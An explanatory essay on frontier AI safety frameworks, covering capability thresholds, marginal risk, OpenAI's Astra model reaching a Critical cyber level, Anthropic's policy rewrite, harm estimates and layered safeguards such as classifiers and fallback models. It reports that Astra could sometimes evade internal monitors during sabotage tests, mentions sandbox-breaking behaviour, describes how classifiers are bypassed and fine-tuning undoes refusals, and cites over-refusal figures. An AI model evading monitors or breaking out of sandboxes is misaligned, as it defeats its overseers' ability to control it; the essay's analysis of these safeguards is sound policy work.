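A model can cross a threshold on ability without crossing one on added harm. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on Firefox. Suppose another company develops a model that is equally good at this and offers it only through its own website. A threshold on ability would apply equally to both models. But criminals can already download GLM 5.3 and run it without any filter, so the new model might add very little harm and might not cross a threshold on added harm.

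A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds, given the other models already available. Considering it can prevent pointless restrictions. When attackers can already use similar models, a filter on the new one would hinder security engineers while barely slowing attackers. But if six companies release similar models within a few months, each can truthfully argue that its own makes little difference, even though the six together may have made attacks much easier.

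A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools, however many capable models have appeared since. Anthropic's higher biological threshold uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline becomes outdated, however. If the same help became available everywhere, models would still cross the threshold, and their users would still bear controls that no longer prevented much.

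OpenAI therefore allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Staying more protective would require little if the other developer had released an open-weight model with no working safeguards, so in practice the condition about overall risk has to be the main constraint.

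Anthropic requires more than the chief executive's approval when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, must also approve the published risk assessment. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose the same risk.

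Thresholds based only on what a model can do would also not cover a model that adds a lot of harm without any new ability. For example, a model could add harm by doing what an expensive model already does at a hundredth of the price.

### Adding controls before the answer is known

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Under a precautionary trigger, the developer adds the controls if it cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

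When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached its lower weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users and stronger security against theft. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 that August, treating the model as having High capability in biology even though it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm.

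In both cases the precaution seems proportionate. The filters covered a narrow range of subjects, so most users would rarely meet them, and the harm they guarded against was very large. They burdened biologists more than other users. Precaution is harder to justify when a control, such as a halt to training, places a heavy burden on everyone.

A precautionary trigger also gets less informative as models improve. Tests such as the virology questions can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and if no other test can either, every new frontier model sets off the trigger. The controls then become permanent, and the threshold no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. A developer could still learn something by setting higher thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

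### The first model to reach Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

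Less than four weeks later, OpenAI was sure. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the test's Chrome flaws during training. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

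This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. It is less clear whether it meets the exact wording of the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems, because the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI evidently read its own rule strictly here, which made its job harder.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing was running under the new controls by 18 August, while many other tasks remained paused. OpenAI had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, but because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and not because of the threshold. On 28 August the company restarted the largest training run it had held back. It formally classed Astra as Critical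 on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

The rule allowed development to continue once OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had listed the response to Critical abilities among the things OpenAI had yet to work out. On 18 August, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI still described the update as future work. In *Path to Astra*, it required safeguards to prevent malicious users from carrying out the attacks that the threshold describes, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI seems to have settled what Critical safeguards had to achieve while it was preparing the model that needed them, and it then decided that the safeguards were good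 enough.

OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on monitoring the reasoning that Astra writes out as it works. But OpenAI disclosed in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules in ordinary tests.

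Because of the threshold, Astra's developers had to move their work into more secure systems, and OpenAI delayed the release. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But the framework was much better for identifying a concern than for determining what would be enough to resolve it.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, no longer makes this commitment unconditionally.

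The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do, whatever its competitors do, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for automated research but little for the lower biological threshold, where the company expects to meet both standards. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses the automated research threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own most privileged staff, including its chief executive. This would probably require security around the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

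Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is mostly a list of things it will do. It will fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and publish the findings subject to outside review. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take them all and still fall short of the safety it recommends. It acknowledges that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about models this advanced.

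Anthropic justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can produce the result that all of them would prefer. The risk to society depends on every frontier developer. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards, the others may carry on, and those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The company that paused falls behind and loses its influence on other developers and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if the company had kept going.

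Each step of the argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how long the pause lasts and how rivals respond. OpenAI held back parts of its work for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and still had one of the two strongest public models that November. A delay of that length evidently doesn't ruin a leading company, though a two-year pause might, since new models arrive every few weeks. The argument also leaves out the possibility that rivals might slow down if a competitor stopped and published convincing evidence of danger. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

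### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the old rule with commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The other applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

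Neither commitment to delay covers the situation that seems most likely, a close race with at least one reckless competitor. The first applies only when Anthropic is far ahead, which would be unusual because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the frontier at the end of 2026. The second applies only when every competitor is being careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. A delay would matter most in such a race, but it would also set Anthropic back most.

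Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Companies rarely show competitors their security arrangements or unreleased models, so "clear evidence" about all of them may never be available. Outside inspection would help, because a commitment to match other companies is worth more when somebody can check what those companies are doing.

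Anthropic also makes a weaker commitment about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a measure that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. This commitment could apply almost immediately and may prove the most useful of the three. In April, the company added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, as every company is.

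### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

The simplest objection to the rewrite is that Anthropic broke its word. A promise to pause is valuable only if it holds when pausing is difficult, and the company withdrew its promise before then. Others had relied on it, at least indirectly, since GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

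The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and other companies made at the Seoul summit not to develop or deploy a model in the most extreme case. That promise had no exception for when a rival continues anyway. If a company known for its caution now finds such an exception necessary, less cautious companies have an excuse to add one too.

A promise that a company wouldn't keep is worse than no promise, because it reassures governments that somebody has dealt with the problem, and they may then put off making rules that would bind every developer. Anthropic thinks the best way to put its recommendations into practice would be through outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers. A company strengthens the case for such bodies when it admits what it can't do alone.

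Strict consequences can also distort the tests. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, the staff who assess a model have a reason to find that it hasn't crossed. The assessment can leave considerable room for this bias. In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, five of the 16 respondents at first answered that the model had crossed the threshold, but the company placed it below. Nothing shows that the consequences influenced that answer, but less disruptive requirements would give staff less reason to argue that a model hasn't crossed.

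These reasons justify admitting that an unlimited, unconditional pause was never credible, but they do less to justify replacing it with so little. Anthropic could have promised to hold back any model that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards for a fixed period, perhaps two months, regardless of what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's experience over the summer suggests that a leading company can withstand such a delay. The promise would not solve a problem that takes years to fix, but it would give governments and other developers time to react, and outsiders could easily tell whether the company had kept it.

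### Thresholds that move

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revision is unavoidable, since a company writing rules in 2023 could not have known much about the models of 2026. But it is hard to tell whether the company has improved a rule or loosened it because a model was about to fall short of it.

The first major revision, in October 2024, was probably an improvement in most respects, even though it relaxed several requirements. Anthropic had promised full tests every three months but found that this left its teams too little time to improve their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer in the scale of training, because nobody could predict abilities accurately enough to calculate one. The company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late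 and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026).

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, which is more likely to result from a widely shared trick than from a theft. The argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before the release.

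The threshold for automated research also changed. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the level of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, and its threshold for automated research refers to the company's entire research staff. A separate rule for AI systems that could carry out sabotage covers some of the same risks. That rule depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, which is arguably closer to the danger than a comparison with a junior employee. Even so, the current threshold for automated research is much higher than the old one, which was within reach of current models.

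The timing of rule changes would be less of a concern if companies judged each model by the rules in force when they started testing it, and applied new rules only from the next model onwards. They could make an exception for changes that add protection, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its trust the power to request an outside review of its risk assessments.

Even a stable framework may not require much. In a December 2025 comparison with industries such as aviation, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

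These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could do better or worse in practice. The researchers also graded the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own. Risk is also harder to quantify for an AI model than for a type of aircraft with decades of flight records. Still, two of the most common gaps concern central parts of an if-then rule. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept or specify the capability level at which they would pause development.

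## Estimating harm to decide how strong the controls should be

To say in numbers how much risk it will accept, a developer needs an estimate of how much harm its model could do. Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to make one in July 2026. They divide misuse into pathways, each a particular kind of attack, such as phishing, and estimate the yearly harm on each:

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

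The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, added up over all pathways. The result is then multiplied by a number that depends on the form of release. A public interface, where anyone can sign up and send requests, counts as 1. Vetted access counts as less than 1, because fewer criminals get in. Open weights can count as more than 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

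Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, estimate the yearly harm from one class of ransomware gang, criminals who lock a company's files and demand payment, by multiplying four numbers. They assume 10 gangs that each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of harm per success, which comes to about $102 million a year. To check the inputs, they calculate that at $165,000 in ransom per success, a ten-person gang would take in about $210,000 per member a year before costs, which is plausible for a criminal business.

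### The cyber example

Anterola and colleagues start from the harm that cybercrime already does. Published estimates range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 of these estimates and produces a new one by scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world. The new estimate includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion in security spending. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

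Anterola and colleagues split this total among ten pathways and estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. For phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion a year. They assume the model leads to 20% more attempts and 12% of the extra attempts succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year.

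| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without the model | Yearly harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email scams, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
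| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | Under $0.1 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The form of release changes the answer enormously. The next table gives the added harm for three possible values of the baseline.

| Form of release | Multiplier | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
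| Public interface | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers vary with the attacker's sophistication. Few amateurs could pass a customer identity check, but a state can pose as a legitimate business, so the multiplier for vetted access is 90 times higher for the most sophisticated attackers than for the least.

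Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate of harm with $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. To bring the estimate below that amount, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public interface allows. On these numbers, vetted access is enough and ordinary filters fall far short. The comparison is loose because the legal figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate is a total for a year of mostly small crimes.

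### How much of this anyone has measured

Only two inputs rest on data: the $500 billion baseline and Mythos Preview's success rate against large companies. For that rate, Anterola and colleagues use the model's record on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that it finished in six of ten attempts. They chose the other inputs themselves, including the split among pathways, the number of extra attempts and all the multipliers.

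The test result has little effect on the total. If the model had never finished the range, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because the figures for phishing and scams don't depend on the test. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but the total would vary only from $58 billion to $76 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of a break-in. They got 8.4%, about a seventh of the test result, and don't explain the difference. Because the total depends so little on what a model can do, this method can't yet help much in deciding whether a new model needs stronger controls than the last one.

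The baseline matters far more, because every figure is proportional to it. But the estimated harm from public access stays above $1 billion across the whole confidence interval. It would be about $2.3 billion even if the baseline included only the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024.

The split among pathways looks doubtful. Two rows made up largely of ransomware account for $155 billion of the baseline, but Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. In their example, the total harm is about five times the ransom, which would imply roughly $4 billion in harm worldwide. Recorded payments miss some ransoms, and large companies may suffer more damage for every dollar they pay, but these factors are unlikely to explain a nearly fortyfold difference.

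The total also leaves out some factors that would raise it and others that would lower it. It counts extra attacks but assumes that the attacks criminals would have made anyway become no more successful. If existing attackers had the same success rates as the new ones in the first three rows of the table, the total would be about $164 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences cancelled half the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, to $18.25 billion. Attackers and defenders also react to each other. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that attacks could multiply once they became very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences.

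The estimate still supports the finding that public access to a model this capable would probably add more than $1 billion of harm a year. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of what cybercrime already costs, so almost any tool that criminals found useful would add more than that. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that cybercrime data are too poor to detect a gradual rise caused by AI, so a regulator could not easily check the estimate afterwards.

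Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed trigger on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model finishes The Last Ones at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. They meant this to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but the lower bound they chose rises above zero after a single success. Kimi K3, which finished once in ten attempts, would therefore trigger them.

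The calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure next. The estimated harm from vetted access would exceed $1 billion if criminals got through a little over three times as often as Anterola and colleagues assumed. An auditor could test that assumption by counting how often false identities pass vetting and how often criminals take over a vetted customer's account.

Company frameworks usually concentrate on single disasters and tend to overlook the harm that small crimes add up to. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack costing $100 billion would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, some ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A 20% rise in ordinary cybercrime would cost as much and seems much more likely.

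### Why biology yields no comparable number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with deaths in place of dollars, but they could not fill it in. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll of a future attack is hypothetical. A bad estimate about bioterrorism could go uncorrected for decades because it can't be checked against regular data like the breach reports and insurance claims that exist for cybercrime.

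An attacker would have to get past several barriers. Some consist mainly of missing information, and others are physical or require skills that people learn only by practice. Current models help most with information. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the information barriers and then a 1% chance of getting past the rest, which makes the overall chance 0.1%. If a model raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8%. The remaining barriers still keep it below 1%, but an eightfold increase matters a great deal if an attack could kill millions. Laboratory automation may also weaken the physical barriers over time.

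No existing test covers the whole chain the way The Last Ones covers a network attack. Anterola and colleagues found no test that is still hard for current models, has been confirmed by several organisations, and runs from start to finish. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but outsiders can't repeat them. Biology is also harder to measure. Experts the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted pointed to natural variation in biological data and the practical know-how that laboratory work requires.

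Expert judgement can be used to estimate harm numerically. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates clear the main technical barriers, and also helps them plan. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reached similar middle estimates, all very uncertain.

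Experience could hardly show whether the estimate is right, because ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of about 90% if the yearly risk were 1.0%, and 98.5% if it were 0.15%. The method also covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can't attach probabilities to disasters they haven't imagined, and propose writing and refining many speculative scenarios before estimating the likelihood and damage of each.

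### What controls cost

Estimates of what controls cost are even scarcer than estimates of the harm they prevent. Going by Anterola and colleagues' central figures, moving a model from filtered public access to vetted access prevents about $39 billion of harm a year. The move is worthwhile if it costs everyone else less than that.

Some of the people the restriction shuts out are defenders. The ability to find security flaws helps both thieves and the companies trying to fix those flaws first, so, as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out, developers can't cleanly restrict one use without affecting the other. If defenders' loss of the model raised cybercrime by 8%, the extra harm would be about $40 billion and the restriction would have achieved nothing. Vetting is supposed to let defenders through, but a bank's security team is probably more likely to apply than the one person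 who looks after the computers at a small firm.

Entire countries can also be cut off from advanced AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), their companies would then lose protection against a growing threat and become less productive than competitors abroad.

Because dangerous requests are rare, filters can also refuse many more legitimate requests than malicious ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that stops 95% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest would refuse about 105 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stopped. That could still be worthwhile if the malicious request might lead to an epidemic and each wrongful refusal delayed someone by ten minutes, but it would not be if the malicious request was for help with a crude phishing email.

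While a release is delayed, users go without the model's benefits. If a model would prevent $12 billion of cybercrime a year, holding it back for a month costs about $1 billion. The loss is much smaller when a similar model is already on sale.

Paperwork burdens small developers most, because a safety analysis costs them nearly as much as it costs a large company. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work and suggests that one analysis could cover a whole category of models. An exemption based on company size alone would go too far, since a small company can release a dangerous model. Exempting developers whose models are well below the frontier would be safer.

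### Absolute and marginal risk

Marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline, unlike absolute risk, which is the total from all models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including the company's own previous model. Developers do not consistently state which one they use, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

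The most dangerous baseline for measuring marginal risk is competitors' current models. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, dismisses the concept as "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". One participant in the discussion thought that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share should still be a third to a tenth of the total risk. Another disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk.

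The arithmetic supports the second participant. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is just under 3%, and removing one developer cuts it by about a third. If each has an 80% chance, the total is 99.2%, and removing one still leaves 96%. Each company's marginal contribution, as a share of the total risk, therefore looks smallest when that risk is highest.

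GovAI gives further reasons for doubt. A company that misjudges a competitor's model may lower its own safeguards by mistake. Some harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, even if a rival's chatbot is equally bad. One careless release can lead several companies to weaken their safeguards at once, and standards can also erode through steps too small for anyone to notice.

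Marginal risk is the right measure of what one company's decision will change. A government that can set rules for every developer should look at absolute risk, because its rules can change the total. Companies that use marginal risk to justify a release should publish both figures, so that readers can see when the total risk is dangerous even though the company's share is small.

### Making society harder to harm

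Restricting a model reduces only the harm that people do with that model. Keeping software up to date, backing up files and training staff to spot scams make every attack less likely to succeed or less harmful if it does, whether or not the attacker uses AI. On the figures above, cybercrime would cause about $568 billion of harm a year if a model as capable as Mythos Preview were public, and measures like these would offset all the harm the model added if they cut that total by 12%.

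In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for putting this kind of resilience at the centre of AI policy. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on keeping models away from attackers or training models to behave well. They call resilience the most neglected defence. The idea of adapting society as well as modifying models is older, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposed a three-step cycle for doing it.

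Delivering security fixes faster is a good example of resilience. It would block attacks like those GLM 5.3 built against Firefox, whichever model the attacker used. Stricter filters on Claude or GPT would not stop an attacker from using an open-weight model.

Resilience is often cheaper when the weakness is easy to fix and many attackers could exploit it. Whether it is cheaper overall depends on what that 12% reduction would cost, and nobody has a good estimate. Organisations already spend around $100 billion a year on security and still suffer heavy losses. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists blamed incentives and liability rules that often reward taking risks rather than reducing them. For example, a software company may save money by shipping a flawed product if its customers bear the damage.

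The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

Some harms may arrive before society can defend against them. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that destroying is easier than building, so people find the harmful uses of a new technology sooner than the constructive ones. Laws and customs then need time to catch up, and Gabe and Shimi think society can no longer absorb such shocks consistently.

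The case for restricting models is stronger in biology than in most of cybersecurity, even though the estimates of harm are less reliable, because defences against a disease can take much longer to put in place. A software company can use a new model to look for flaws in its own product before attackers do, and one fix protects everyone who installs it, although a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody can update. Defending against a new disease requires vaccines, protective equipment and trained staff, which can take months or years to provide. Many people could die before the lessons of a first attack led to a better defence.

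Restriction and resilience can also work together. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but its value depends on how people use it. A one-month delay in releasing a model that finds browser flaws would achieve much more if browser makers could use the model during that month.

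## Safeguards on use and access

Suppose a graduate student asks Claude Fable 5 why an experiment with a virus keeps failing. Anthropic has already checked the student's account and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate AI systems called classifiers check the question and the answer for signs of danger. If a classifier flags the exchange, a weaker model may answer instead. Anthropic can later review the exchange and close the account.

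Developers use several layers of safeguards because each one misses some misuse. If three layers each independently missed a tenth of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But if all three missed the same attacks, one in ten would get through. Layers that work in different ways therefore protect better than several copies of one layer.

Anthropic at first limited models as capable as Fable 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters.

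### Account and identity checks

An account check can be as simple as confirming an email address, or as strict as asking for proof of identity and employment. Simple checks keep out some banned users and slow down anyone trying to open hundreds of accounts. They miss anyone with a false identity, a stolen account or no record of misuse. Simple checks need very little computing, but strict checks take time, collect personal data and exclude people who lack the right documents.

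Developers sometimes can't verify the information they need to enforce an access restriction. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, the company had to suspend access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The strictest checks are for people who want fewer restrictions, such as organisations that apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. There are far fewer figures on how many impostors pass this kind of vetting than on classifiers, even though the estimated harm from vetted access depends heavily on how many pass.

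### Refusals learned in training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of good refusals and rewarding answers that people, or other AI models, rate as safe. This safeguard adds almost no delay or computation because no extra system has to run when a request arrives.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in seven languages without its usual filters to see how well the model works alone. It responded safely to 97.09% of harmful requests and refused 0.03% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.

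Written instructions alone can shift the balance between unsafe responses and wrongful refusals. Fable 5 responded unsafely to about 3.1% of harmful requests without any instructions, and to about 1.5% with the standing instructions from Anthropic's Claude app. With those instructions, the rate of wrongful refusals also rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but leaves its abilities in place, so users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by presenting the request differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, anyone who can train the model further can sometimes undo the refusals with a few dozen harmful examples.

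### Classifiers

A classifier judges the conversation separately from the model that answers, so it may still block a request that gets past the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19.

Newer systems save computation by giving most conversations only a quick check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a danger score as the model writes. The probe averages this score over a stretch of text so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the score is high enough, a small language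 model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

The researchers ran this system in the background for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The system needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the improvement for users look larger than it was. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on real traffic, it flagged only 0.073% of requests. The 0.05% also includes any flagged requests that were dangerous, so the share of wrongly flagged requests may be lower.

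Attackers can still get past classifiers, but doing so may leave them with a less capable model. Two attack methods reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The large difference between these two results suggests that someone could find a method that reduces the model's capability less.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and a narrow range of work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a similar fallback. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger them, according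 to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but the rest were concentrated in a few subjects. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% for wrongful refusals doesn't reflect this, presumably because a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 doesn't count as a refusal.

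For the graduate student, an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than none. An attacker may also get an answer, although Opus 4.8 has some filters of its own. The protection therefore depends on how much weaker Opus 4.8 is than Fable 5, which varies greatly by task. The next table compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, used here as a stand-in for Fable 5 without its filters, on three of Anthropic's cyber tests.

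| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working attack on part of Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Progress towards attacks on part of Chrome (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Known software flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Switching to Opus 4.8 removes most of the ability to build the Firefox attacks but barely affects the ability to reproduce known flaws. Using Opus 4.8 for requests to reproduce known flaws therefore prevents very little.

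The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, so the model could do some of the work first. The test also measured detection of attacks that nobody was trying to hide, which is easier than stopping a determined attacker.

Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. The filters blocked almost all biology at first, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could answer many more everyday health questions after that, but virology questions still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the student would have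 noticed no difference.

In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic described the model's safeguards as equally strong. If that is right, much of the earlier blocking came from imprecise classifiers and did little to prevent misuse.

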